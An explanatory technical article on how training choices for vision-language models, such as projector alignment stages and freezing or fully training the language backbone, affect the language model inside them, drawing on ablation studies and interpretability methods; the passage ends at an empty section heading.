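# How training choices in vision-language models change the language model inside them

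## What are the parts of a vision-language model, and in what stages is it trained?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can answer a question about a photograph or transcribe a scanned page. Most open VLMs are built by training a connection between a pretrained vision encoder, which turns an image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to two systems, Frozen (2021) and Flamingo (2022), and says developers reuse existing encoders and language models because good ones are increasingly expensive to train and open ones are freely available.

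The language model is therefore trained on text before it is given any images. In that text-only state it is called the base language model, and as part of the finished VLM it is called the language backbone. The backbone's weights may be identical to the base model's or very different, depending on what the builders chose to train. Those choices affect how well the VLM handles images. They may also affect what the model can still do with plain text, and whether researchers' findings about the base model's internals still hold for the backbone.

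Joining pretrained parts in this way is called late fusion. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) still describes it as a prevailing method, alongside a growing shift to early fusion, where the training data includes images from the start. An early-fusion model has no earlier text-only version to compare it with, so questions about what image training changed apply mainly to late fusion.

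### One image, one question

LLaVA-1.5 is a good running example because it is simple and fully open, and many controlled studies start from it, although it dates from October 2023, which is old for this field. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) show it a picture of a man in a yellow shirt ironing clothes on the back of a car and ask what color his shirt is.

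The image goes first to the vision encoder, a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 24 × 24 = 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. Each patch's vector also depends on the rest of the image, because the encoder's layers exchange information between patches.

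The projector then converts each of these vectors to the format of a word embedding, the vector that a language model looks up for each word or piece of a word. In LLaVA-1.5 the projector is a two-layer perceptron (two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them), and it handles every patch separately. Its 576 outputs are the visual tokens, each with 4,096 numbers in the version with a 7-billion-parameter language model.

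The language model is Vicuna v1.5, a descendant of Meta's Llama 2 with further training on conversations. It receives the visual tokens and the embedded words of the question as one sequence, in which the image takes up far more room than the question, and it computes a probability for each possible next token. The answer comes out as "Yellow". Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Prismatic VLMs*, write the whole path as a composition of functions:

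answer = LM([F(V(image)); embed(text)])

V is the vision encoder, with weights ω; F is the projector, with weights ψ; LM is the language model, with weights θ. The semicolon means that the two sequences stand end to end. Every training example supplies a correct answer, and training adjusts weights to reduce

L(ω, ψ, θ) = −log p(answer | image, prompt) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | image, prompt, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. This is ordinary next-token prediction, the same objective that trained the base language model, with an image added to what comes before. In the original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced half a year earlier, the sum runs over the answer and the marker that ends it, and over nothing else. So the loss contains no term for predicting the image, none that pulls visual tokens toward actual word embeddings,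 and none that holds the language model near its starting point. If any of those things happens, it is a by-product of getting answers right or of the way the builders set up the training.

Each training stage can then be described by which of ω, ψ and θ it updates. A component is frozen if its weights stay fixed during the stage, and unfrozen otherwise. A frozen component still takes part in the calculation. When only the projector is trained, the error signal travels back to it through every layer of the frozen language model, so the projector learns to produce inputs that this particular model can use. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between freezing and full training. It keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to it. Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) point out in *What matters when building vision-language models?* that builders can merge these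 additions into the original matrices after training, so they add no computation when the model runs.

### Visual tokens or cross-attention

Placing visual tokens in the input sequence is one of two common ways to join image and text. The other keeps the image out of the sequence and adds new layers to the language model that bring image information into its processing of the text.

The difference is easiest to see in the attention operation, the step by which a transformer moves information between positions. Each position forms a query, compares it with keys at other positions, and collects a weighted mixture of their values. Suppose an image with N visual vectors y comes after the K-th text token. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, give the attention of a later text token x_T in both designs, which in slightly simplified notation is:

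token insertion: MHA(x_T | x₁ … x_K, y₁ … y_N, x_K₊₁ … x_T)

cross-attention: MHA(x_T | x₁ … x_T) + MHA′(x_T | y₁ … y_N)

MHA stands for multi-head attention, with the query written before the bar and the keys and values after it. With token insertion, a single attention operation covers both words and image, using the language model's existing weights. With cross-attention, the existing operation covers only the words, and a new one, whose separate weights are marked by the prime, adds information from the image.

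The second design comes from DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), which froze language models of up to 70 billion parameters and put new cross-attention blocks between their layers. A newly initialized block would normally disrupt a trained network's output, so *Flamingo* multiplies each block's output by tanh(α), where α is a learnable number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the model's output at the first step is identical to that of the text-only model, and images affect it only as training changes α. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adds a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer, which adds about 100 billion parameters to the 405-billion-parameter model.

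Böhle and colleagues count five differences between cross-attention and token insertion. Cross-attention adds parameters and layers, handles text and images in separate attention steps, and in their version lets a word attend only to the most recent image. The fifth difference matters most for studying the language model itself. Inserted visual tokens pass through every layer of the language model and change at each one, while in a cross-attention model the image vectors stay outside and only the text positions are updated. Token insertion therefore uses the same attention and feed-forward weights for words and image patches, so if those weights are unfrozen, training on images directly changes how the model processes text.

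Token insertion is now the dominant design, though its advantage over cross-attention may be smaller than its popularity suggests. When Böhle and colleagues trained the same 2-billion-parameter language model both ways on the same data, cross-attention scored about 1.5 percent lower on average. The gap was wider on ChartQA, a test of chart reading, where cross-attention scored 75.9 and token insertion scored 80.0. But it needed about half the memory to train. In their work on the model Idefics2, Laurençon and colleagues found that cross-attention did better when both pretrained parts were frozen, but token insertion did better when those parts were adapted with LoRA.

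Cross-attention models do not always leave the language model unchanged. Flamingo does, because its builders froze the language model. In the matched comparison in *CASA*, the language model was trained along with the new layers. Training for the cross-attention model in *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) begins with only the projector and the cross-attention layers, but instruction tuning updates the full model. There are also hybrids, such as the model in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which inserts visual tokens in the usual way and also adds image features from three depths of the vision encoder to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers.

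### The LLaVA-1.5 recipe

LLaVA-1.5 is trained in two stages. The first, an alignment stage, trains only the projector and keeps both CLIP and Vicuna frozen. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the projector has about 21 million weights, roughly 0.3 percent of the model. The training data are 558,000 images with captions. As the original LLaVA paper explains, each image is paired with a request for a brief description, drawn at random from several, and the existing caption serves as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues liken this stage to "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM".

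The second stage is instruction tuning, on 665,000 examples of requests with answers. The projector and the language model both learn, while the vision encoder remains frozen. About 158,000 of the examples come from the original LLaVA. GPT-4 wrote these from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the pictures. Most of the rest come from academic datasets, in which the model answers questions about photographs, reads text off book covers, and describes or locates regions of an image. Answers in these datasets tend to be one word. To keep the model from answering everything that briefly, the builders appended an instruction to give a single word or phrase.

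About 40,000 examples, or 6 percent, contain no image. They are conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT that was also used to fine-tune Vicuna. The text-only examples therefore largely repeat data the language model had already learned from, which may help explain why a LLaVA-type model can keep its ability to converse. The proper baseline for LLaVA-1.5 is also Vicuna v1.5, because a researcher who compares it with Llama 2 will mistake the effects of Vicuna's chat training for effects of images.

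In the first stage, Liu and colleagues trained the projector with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 256. In the second, they used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128. One pass through the data on eight A100 graphics processors took about 2,200 updates and 6 hours in the first stage, and about 5,200 updates and 20 hours in the second. Only the second stage updates the language model, and each update is small.

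Later recipes also begin by training the projector alone, but they differ in what follows. For the vision-language version of Zamba2, described in *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* (2026), the projector is first trained on a 558,000-image LLaVA caption set, only to give it a good starting point. The full model is then trained on about 30 billion tokens. This second stage is multimodal pretraining, which is large-scale training on image and text data before instruction tuning. LLaVA-1.5 skips it, while Qwen3-VL has all its weights trained on some 2.1 trillion tokens. LLaVA-1.5's instruction examples would total under 1.4 billion tokens even if each one filled the model's 2,048-token limit, so the language model inside Qwen3-VL went through more than a thousand times as much multimodal training.

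At the other extreme, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, trained only a projector of 50 million parameters. It connected a frozen encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only model of 743 billion parameters. The combined system scored 56.8 percent on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, and 42.3 percent without the images. A VLM can evidently be useful even when training leaves its language model's weights unchanged.

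| Model | How the image enters | First stage trains | Later training updates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | Cross-attention | New layers and the module that condenses image features | No later stage in the basic recipe | Alayrac and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Visual tokens | Projector | Projector and language model | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL | Visual tokens, plus additions to three layers | Projector | All weights | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
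| Zamba2-VL | Visual tokens | Projector | All weights | *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* |
| MOSS-VL | Cross-attention | Projector and new layers | All weights, in instruction tuning | *MOSS-VL Technical Report* |
| GLM-5.2 with adapter | Visual tokens | Projector | Projector | Lee and colleagues |

### Captions, interleaved documents and plain text

Apart from instruction examples, builders use three kinds of data. One is caption data, which pairs each image with a short description. These pairs are easy to gather because web pages often include alternative text for images, and the LAION collection alone has 5 billion of them. But Laurençon and colleagues describe web captions as often noisy, ungrammatical or too brief, and many builders now have another model rewrite them.

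Interleaved data are whole documents with several images among longer passages of text. For Flamingo, DeepMind extracted them from about 43 million web pages and kept each image at its original place in the text. OBELICS, an open equivalent, has 141 million documents and 353 million images. The third kind is plain text, which builders mix in to preserve the language model's abilities. The Qwen team included it in every stage that trained the full model.

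Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained VLMs of about 300 million parameters on each mixture and estimated how much a token of each kind contributes to learning ordinary text. If a plain-text token counts as 1, a token from an interleaved document counts as about 0.77 and a token from caption data as about 0.44. Unlike strings of short captions, interleaved documents resemble the web text that language models are trained on.

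### Tools for looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's weights and activations to work out how it produces its outputs. A few of its ideas are enough to ask how training on images changes a language model.

The residual stream is the running vector that a transformer keeps at each position in the sequence. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back. Leaving out some normalization, if h is the vector entering a layer, then

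a = h + Attention(h, earlier positions)

h′ = a + MLP(a)

and h′ goes on to the next layer (MLP is the layer's feed-forward part). At a word's position the stream starts as a word embedding. At a visual token's position it starts as whatever the projector produced, and everything the language model then does with that patch takes the form of additions to it.

A feature is a direction in these activations that stands for some recognizable property of the input. There might be one for the color yellow, so that the stream extends further along that direction when yellow is relevant. Language models appear to use many more features than their vectors have dimensions, which means that features overlap and single coordinates rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to untangle them. It encodes an activation h into a long list of feature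 strengths f, and decodes the list into an approximation ĥ:

f = ReLU(W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. For an h with 4,096 entries, f might have 30,000 or more. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while penalizing or capping the number of nonzero entries in f, so that each activation is approximated by a sum of a few columns of W_dec. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. Researchers label an entry of f by looking at which inputs make it large. The fraction of variance unexplained, which is the share of the variation in h that the SAE fails to reproduce, indicates how well the dictionary fits.

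A circuit is the set of attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) and other components that together carry out one computation, such as finding a name earlier in a sentence and repeating it. Researchers usually find circuits by activation patching. For example, they might use two pictures that differ only in the color of a man's shirt, which is yellow in one and red in the other. They run the model on the yellow picture and store the activation at some layer and position. Then they run it on the red picture, but replace the activation at that layer and position with the stored one. If the model's answer moves from "red" toward "yellow", the stored activation carries information about the shirt's color that the model uses. Repeating this for many components shows which ones matter.

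Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's behavior. They average the activations for inputs that have some property, subtract the average for inputs that lack it, and add a multiple of the difference, v, to the residual stream while the model runs, so h becomes h + cv. They can also use a feature direction from an SAE instead of v.

Researchers developed most of these tools on text-only language models, and *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) treats it as an open question whether they can be adapted to models that also take images. The tools' results are specific to the model they came from. An SAE's matrices are fit to the activations of one layer, a circuit is a list of specific heads, and a steering vector is a direction in one model's activation space. If training on images changes θ, these results may no longer fit the model.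 Anyone who wants to reuse them in a VLM, for instance to avoid training new SAEs, needs to know how much the model changed.

Freezing the weights avoids that problem, but visual tokens are still a kind of input the base model never received. The logit lens is one way to check how the model represents them. It scores a layer's activations against the model's output vocabulary to find the closest word. Lee and colleagues applied it to GLM-5.2, whose weights were unchanged from the text-only model, using a picture of a dog on grass. "Dog" became the top word on the dog's patches only in the middle layers, which would suggest that the language model builds the concept itself. They then used a Jacobian lens, which also approximates the effect of the remaining layers on the activation. With this lens, the same model's activations on those patches read as "dog" from layer 12 of 78, and they concluded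 that the encoder and projector had delivered the concept ready-made.

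## Does a separate alignment stage make a difference?

The usual reason for an alignment stage like LLaVA-1.5's is that only the projector starts from random weights. Its first outputs are effectively noise, and the language model would learn from that noise if it were trained at the same time.

### The noisy-projector argument

Suppose LLaVA-1.5's builders skipped the first stage and trained on the ironing picture with both the projector and the language model unfrozen. The random projector turns the 576 patch vectors into 576 visual tokens that resemble no word embedding. At the position where the model should predict "Yellow", attention mixes these tokens into the residual stream. The prediction is poor, the loss is high, and an error signal travels back through the network. Take any weight matrix W in the language model, which multiplies an input vector xₜ at each position t. Its gradient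 is

∂L/∂W = Σₜ δₜ xₜᵀ

where δₜ is the error signal that reaches the matrix's output at position t. The sum runs over every position, and most positions hold visual tokens. Most of its terms therefore depend on the projector's random starting weights, and the update fits W to inputs that will soon look quite different. But W also processes words, so the same update can disturb what the model learned from text. This kind of loss is called catastrophic forgetting.

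An alignment stage avoids this by training only the projector at first. By the time the builders unfreeze the language model, the visual tokens carry information it can use. The survey *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (2025) lists reduced forgetting as a benefit of keeping the language model frozen during alignment.

It is less clear how much damage skipping the stage would do. The learning rate usually starts near zero and rises over the first 3 percent of training, about 156 of LLaVA-1.5's 5,200 second-stage updates. The standard optimizer, AdamW, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a huge gradient does not cause an equally huge step. The projector is also learning, so its output does not stay meaningless for long.

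Builders can also avoid the noise by setting all the projector's weights to zero at the start, which makes every visual token identical at first. Google did this in its 3-billion-parameter model PaliGemma and trained every part of the model during multimodal pretraining. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, were more worried about the vision encoder, because its error signal comes through a language model that has not yet learned to use its output. They raised the encoder's learning rate slowly to protect it.

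### The Prismatic ablation

To test the alignment stage, Karamcheti and colleagues reproduced LLaVA-1.5 with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, then trained both sizes again without that stage, going straight to instruction tuning. They evaluated the models on twelve benchmarks: four with open-ended questions about images, four that require the coordinates of a described object (localization), and four harder tests of spatial relations, counting, hallucinated objects and diagrams.

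Because the benchmarks use different scales, they converted each score s on benchmark b to

z = (s − μ_b) / σ_b

where μ_b and σ_b are the mean and standard deviation on that benchmark across all the models in the study. They then averaged z over the twelve benchmarks. The single-stage models did better overall (p = 0.00558, against a threshold of 0.01), and skipping the stage saved 20–25 percent of the training cost.

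Most of the improvement was in localization, where the four scores rose by an average of 3.0 points in the smaller model and 2.8 in the larger one. The other eight scores rose by an average of only 0.2 and 0.7. Three of the four localization benchmarks are variants of one dataset, RefCOCO, so similar gains count three times. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, the single-stage models did worse, scoring 44.5 against 46.4 at the smaller size and 48.0 against 48.7 at the larger. One possible reason for the pattern is that a projector can learn to support one-sentence captions without preserving exact positions, but this is untested. The p-value also gives little information about how much the scores would vary between training runs, since Karamcheti and colleagues fixed the random initialization and the order of the data.

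The experiment is useful to a builder choosing between these two recipes. It is weaker evidence about freezing the language model, because removing the alignment stage also changes other things. The model no longer sees the 558,000 captions and gets about 2,200 fewer updates. The projector learns only at the instruction-tuning rate, which is fifty times lower than its rate in the alignment stage. A cleaner test would train both models on the same captions and instruction examples, and freeze the language model during caption training in only one of them.

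*NextFlow* (2026) ran a test closer to that design, putting a new vision component into an existing VLM and training the connector and the output layer either one after the other or together. The two versions performed comparably after identical fine-tuning. But neither schedule updated the main body of the language model during alignment, so the test cannot show whether a noisy connector damages it.

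### Later tests disagree

*Cambrian-1* (Tong, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion from Karamcheti and colleagues. The team connected 23 vision encoders to Vicuna 7B and trained the projector on 0, 0.5 million or 1.2 million examples before identical instruction tuning. Training the projector first helped, and more data generally helped further, though results on knowledge benchmarks were mixed. Many of the encoders had learned from images without any text, so they might need more alignment than CLIP. Adding the stage also added training data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the stage from that of the extra data.

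Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, separated the two. They compared three starting points for instruction tuning: a projector trained on the 558,000 captions, a random one, and one computed directly from statistics by a method they call PORTAL. Leaving out the projector's nonlinearity, PORTAL maps a patch vector x to Wx + b, with

W = V_t diag(σ_t / σ_s) V_sᵀ

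b = μ_t − W μ_s

The subscript s marks the encoder's patch vectors and t marks the language model's word embeddings. For each set, μ is the mean, the columns of V are the 512 directions of greatest variation, and σ is the spread along each direction. The method gives visual tokens roughly the same center and spread as word embeddings. It pairs directions only by rank of spread, so it has no way to link a picture of a dog to the word "dog". It needs about 1,000 images and no captions, and runs in under 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

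The table gives average scores on 16 benchmarks after identical instruction tuning, as reported by Gröger and colleagues.

| Language model | Encoder | Trained projector | Random projector | PORTAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | CLIP | 48.0 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | SigLIP | 49.0 | 40.5 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLIP | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLIP | 41.6 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
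| Qwen 2.5 7B | CLIP | 52.6 | 48.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | CLIP | 37.6 | 37.7 | 39.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | CLIP | 43.8 | 40.5 | 42.2 |

Starting from a random projector did not lower the score in some pairs, but lowered it by 17.5 percent in the worst one. PORTAL recovered most or all of the loss without using captions. This suggests that the alignment stage helps mainly by putting visual tokens into a range that the language model can handle, and that what the model learns from captions matters less. Reading may be an exception, because in the two pairs where PORTAL fell clearly short of the trained projector, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 2, the gap was mostly on text and chart benchmarks.

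Gröger and colleagues also found that the alignment stage needs little data. With a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, 10 to 20 percent of the captions gave most of the benefit. A larger set of 1.2 million captions did no better, and scores peaked after 40 percent of it had been used. By contrast, Tong and colleagues found in *Cambrian-1* that more data helps, using captions from the same source but a larger language model and many more encoders.

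The first row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the Prismatic result, because it uses the same encoder, language model and training data as the smaller Prismatic model. On AI2D, a test about diagrams that both studies used, skipping the stage lowered the score by 3.0 points in one study and raised it by 0.4 in the other. Some of the overall disagreement arises because Gröger and colleagues did not include the RefCOCO tests, but that cannot explain the difference on AI2D. It may matter that Karamcheti and colleagues capped the size of each gradient and Gröger and colleagues did not. A cap limits the influence of unusually large early gradients, which are expected under the noisy-projector argument. Running both the one-stage and two-stage versions with and without the cap would test this.

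A language model that is already damaged may need the alignment stage too. *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) removed layers from a language model, repaired it by training on text, and then aligned the projector. Skipping alignment lowered scores, but by less than the 3.68 points lost by skipping the repair.

### Scores are not internals

The noisy-projector argument is about damage to the language model, but all three main studies measured answers to questions about images, so their results are only a rough check for such damage. When Tong and colleagues withheld the images, scores on AI2D, ScienceQA, MMMU and MathVista fell by less than 5 percent, so these four benchmarks depend mostly on the language model. Gröger and colleagues used all four. With Vicuna and SigLIP, the pair whose results worsened most with a random projector, the average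 of the four dropped by only about one point, while the score for reading scanned documents fell from 25.3 to 8.9. That looks more like poor vision than forgetting. With Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the average of the four dropped by about four points, as much as the overall average.

There is some evidence from inside a model, but it comes from robotics. For *Evo-1* (2025), researchers attached new robot-control modules to a pretrained VLM. When they trained everything together from the start, the VLM's attention maps lost their focus on the relevant objects. When they first trained the new modules with the VLM frozen, the maps kept that focus, and the robot performed better at every level of difficulty. This fits the argument well, although attention maps are a loose measure and the new modules were not image projectors.

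Even when two recipes score equally, the models may differ inside, because more than one solution can produce a good score. Gröger and colleagues trained two projectors on the same captions from different random starting points. Both scored about 80 on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, but averaging their weights produced a projector that scored 0.7. Part of that drop may be trivial, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing what it computes.

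Skipping the alignment stage may also change the language backbone more, because the projector starts further from a useful mapping and learns more slowly, so the language model may have to adapt more. If so, a single-stage VLM could match a two-stage one on every benchmark and still have drifted further from its base model. None of these ablations measured that drift, although Karamcheti and colleagues released the models needed to measure it.

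### Other things called stages

The Prismatic result applies to a first stage that trains only the projector, but "multi-stage training" often refers to something else. *VILA* (2023) describes three stages. Stage 0 trains only the projector, following earlier practice. Stage 1 trains the projector and language model on about 50 million images, and stage 2 is instruction tuning. Stage 1 is multimodal pretraining, so the Prismatic ablation is not a reason to drop it.

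Both of Idefics2's pretraining stages train the whole model, with LoRA for some of the weights, so neither is a projector-only stage. The first limits images to 384 pixels, and the second raises the limit to 980 and adds PDF documents, whose text would be illegible at the lower resolution. Laurençon and colleagues point out that these stages differ from the ones in the Prismatic study. When they unfroze all the weights of a token-insertion model, training diverged, and unfreezing the parts gradually did not fix it. This suggests that a randomly initialized projector is not the only cause of instability.

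PaliGemma's "Stage1" trains every component on a billion examples. Beyer and colleagues found that skipping it gave the worst results of any pretraining length they tried. This experiment and the Prismatic one removed different things, so their results don't conflict, though the stage numbers alone might suggest they do.

### What recent recipes do

Many builders still train the projector first, including those of Qwen3-VL, Zamba2-VL and the model in *GroundAnything* (2026). *GroundAnything* then unfreezes everything and trains on more than 700 billion tokens in total. It describes the first stage as a way to align visual features with the language model's input space, while for Zamba2-VL the stated purpose is to give the projector a good starting point. These purposes explain why builders include the stage, but they don't show that the final model needs it.

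*LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a direct test with Liquid AI's LFM2-VL. Liquid AI first trains the connector, its name for the projector, with everything else frozen. It then trains all components on a mixture that begins as pure text and falls steadily to 30 percent text over the first 5 percent of steps. Ablations showed that this gradual introduction of images makes the connector-only stage unnecessary. The noisy-projector argument offers a plausible explanation, because image examples are rare while the projector is at its worst, and most of the gradient comes from ordinary text.

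LFM2-VL's developers kept the stage anyway because it did no harm. It is also a small part of a large training run. Zamba2-VL's first stage uses 558,000 images, which would be about 0.3 billion tokens at LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens per image, or roughly 1 percent of the 30 billion in the next stage. The 20–25 percent saving from skipping alignment in the Prismatic study came from a recipe with very little training after that stage.

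## What changes when the language model is frozen, lightly adapted or fully trained?

After any alignment stage, builders can keep the language model frozen, adapt it lightly with LoRA, or train all of its weights.

### What freezing guarantees

When a prompt contains no image, the VLM doesn't use the encoder or the projector. If θ still has its original values, the VLM therefore gives every possible next token the same probability as the base language model would. This follows from the design, so builders don't need a text benchmark to confirm it. For example, *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) describes a model that turns text, images and sound into vectors for search. The model's text path uses only weights that are bit-identical to those of the pretrained Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

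The same holds for a cross-attention model whose new layers do nothing without an image. *NVLM* (2024), NVIDIA's report on its own family of VLMs, therefore lists a change of exactly zero on text benchmarks for Meta's Llama 3 vision models.

Freezing the language model guarantees unchanged behavior only when the prompt contains no image. Lee and colleagues trained only their projector, using answers that came after an empty reasoning block, and the combined system largely stopped reasoning before it answered. Because the language model's weights had not changed, the visual tokens alone must have suppressed the reasoning. Reinforcement learning on math problems shown as images restored it, again by updating only the projector.

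### VILA's comparison

*VILA* contains the best-known test of what is lost by freezing the language model. It built VLMs on Llama 2 7B and trained them on about 25 million images from MMC4, a collection of web documents that interleave images and text, before instruction tuning. It compared four versions, varying the stages in which the language model was trained. Three used a Transformer block as the projector, to give the frozen versions enough trainable capacity, and the fourth used a single linear layer.

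Each cell in the table gives a version's score with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), then its score with four (four-shot). The column headings name the stages in which the language model was trained. OKVQA consists of questions that require outside knowledge, and both it and TextVQA are scored by accuracy. COCO and Flickr are captioning tests scored by CIDEr.

| Test | Neither stage | Instruction tuning only | Both stages | Both stages, linear projector |
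|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | 10.4 / 19.2 | 47.1 / 47.7 | 44.8 / 49.8 | 45.2 / 50.3 |
| TextVQA | 14.8 / 23.1 | 37.2 / 36.6 | 38.5 / 38.8 | 39.7 / 40.2 |
| COCO | 17.4 / 60.2 | 109.4 / 88.0 | 112.3 / 113.5 | 115.7 / 118.5 |
| Flickr | 11.0 / 47.4 | 73.6 / 58.1 | 71.5 / 72.9 | 74.2 / 74.7 |
| Average | 13.4 / 37.5 | 66.8 / 57.6 | 66.8 / 68.8 | 68.7 / 70.9 |

*VILA* found that freezing the language model throughout training gave very poor results. Freezing it only during multimodal pretraining did not lower the zero-shot average but lowered the four-shot average by 11.2 points. The paper therefore concludes that the language model must be trained during pretraining for the VLM to pick up tasks from examples in the prompt (in-context learning). Only the fully frozen version is guaranteed to keep the original language model's behavior on text-only input, because instruction tuning changes the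 weights in all the others.

Captioning accounts for about 90 percent of that 11.2-point gap. Training the language model during pretraining raised the four-shot score by only about 2 points on each of the two question-answering tests, but by 25.5 points on COCO, the captioning test. When the language model was frozen during pretraining, adding four worked examples lowered the COCO score from 109.4 to 88.0. *VILA* notes that the instruction data consisted mostly of questions and answers, so captioning was the less familiar task.

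The fully frozen version also complicates the claim about in-context learning. Worked examples helped it far more than they helped the other three versions, nearly tripling its average score. It still scored lowest, but it could clearly use the examples. They may have helped so much because they showed the model what kind of answer the tests required, which it had never learned.

### The deep embedding alignment hypothesis

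*VILA* offers an explanation for the four-shot results. Visual tokens enter the language model as vectors unlike those of words. The paper hypothesizes that if the two kinds of vector come to have similar distributions in the deeper layers, the model can process images and words together, and abilities it learned from text, such as in-context learning, carry over to images. Training the projector alone would align the distributions only in the shallow layers, while training the language model would also align them in the deeper ones.

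To check this, the researchers compared visual and text vectors layer by layer with a Chamfer distance, which matches every vector in one set with its closest counterpart in the other. They used cosine similarity, so that only the directions of the vectors mattered and not their lengths. For N visual vectors v and M text vectors t at one layer, a symmetric measure of this kind is

similarity = ½ [ (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, tⱼ) + (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(vᵢ, tⱼ) ]

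A value near 1 means that almost every visual vector points the same way as some text vector, and almost every text vector points the same way as some visual vector. Similarity in the deeper layers was lowest when the language model was trained only during instruction tuning, higher when it was trained in both stages, and highest when it was trained in both stages with the linear projector. The four-shot average rose in the same order, from 57.6 to 68.8 to 70.9.

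The link between visual-text alignment and four-shot scores is a correlation across three models, the last of which also has a different projector from the other two. Nobody changed the alignment while holding the rest of the training constant, so training the language model may have raised alignment and scores separately. A simpler possible explanation is practice with multiple images. MMC4 documents contain four images on average, while the instruction data had one image per example, so only the language models trained during pretraining had practice with several images in a row, as in a four-shot prompt. A direct test would add a loss term that pulls visual and text vectors together in deep layers, leave everything else the same, and check whether four-shot scores rise.

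More recent evidence shows that visual and text vectors can converge in deep layers without training the language model. In frozen GLM-5.2, Lee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the average visual token and the average text token. It rose from 0.02 at the start to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. Their measure is cruder than *VILA*'s, because two averages can be close even when few individual vectors are, for instance if every vector in a deep layer shares one large component. Still, the result counts against the idea that a frozen language model can support only shallow alignment.

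### Other estimates of the cost

Freezing weights during pretraining reduced performance more in PaliGemma. Beyer and colleagues pretrained one version with all weights trainable and another with only a linear connector trainable, then fine-tuned both on each test task. The fully trained version averaged 77.2 and the other 70.7. The second version also had a frozen vision encoder, but freezing the encoder alone made no difference after fine-tuning, so most of the 6.5-point loss probably came from freezing the language model.

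*PaliGemma* gives little support to the common explanation that a small projector lacks the capacity to make up for a frozen language model. Replacing the linear connector with a two-layer perceptron lowered the frozen version's average to 69.7. A two-layer perceptron is still small, however, and larger additions do help. *NVLM* compares frozen and trained language models in a cross-attention VLM, where the new layers add much more capacity. The table compares two versions with a 72-billion-parameter language model, one frozen during instruction tuning and the other trained.

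| Test | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| MMMU, validation set (college-level questions) | 54.4 | 57.4 |
| MathVista (math with images) | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 76.4 | 82.9 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 76.2 | 84.2 |

Freezing barely lowered scores on ordinary photographs but lowered them by 6 to 8 points on charts, documents and diagrams. A builder whose users mostly ask about photographs could therefore use this design to keep the guarantee with little loss in performance. The design is less attractive for document reading, where the frozen 72-billion-parameter model did worse than a trained 34-billion-parameter model.

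It is hard to know how much of such a gap is due to a limit of the frozen language model. Lee and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 with its projector scored 50.9 percent on the single-image tasks in BLINK, a test of visual perception, against 41.7 percent without the images. On tasks with several images, including the images added only 1.8 points. But when they trained the projector on 1,000 further examples of one skill, matching points between images, accuracy on that BLINK task rose from 26.2 to 56.4 percent. The frozen language model could therefore do the task when given better input. They did not train a version with the language model unfrozen, so they could not estimate how much freezing it reduces accuracy at that scale.

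Developers can also add new trainable weights and leave the original ones frozen. *X-Fusion* (2025) pairs the frozen text block in every layer with a trainable copy that processes visual tokens. The copies can change freely during training, but together they add a second set of weights about as large as the language model.

### Why earlier work favored freezing

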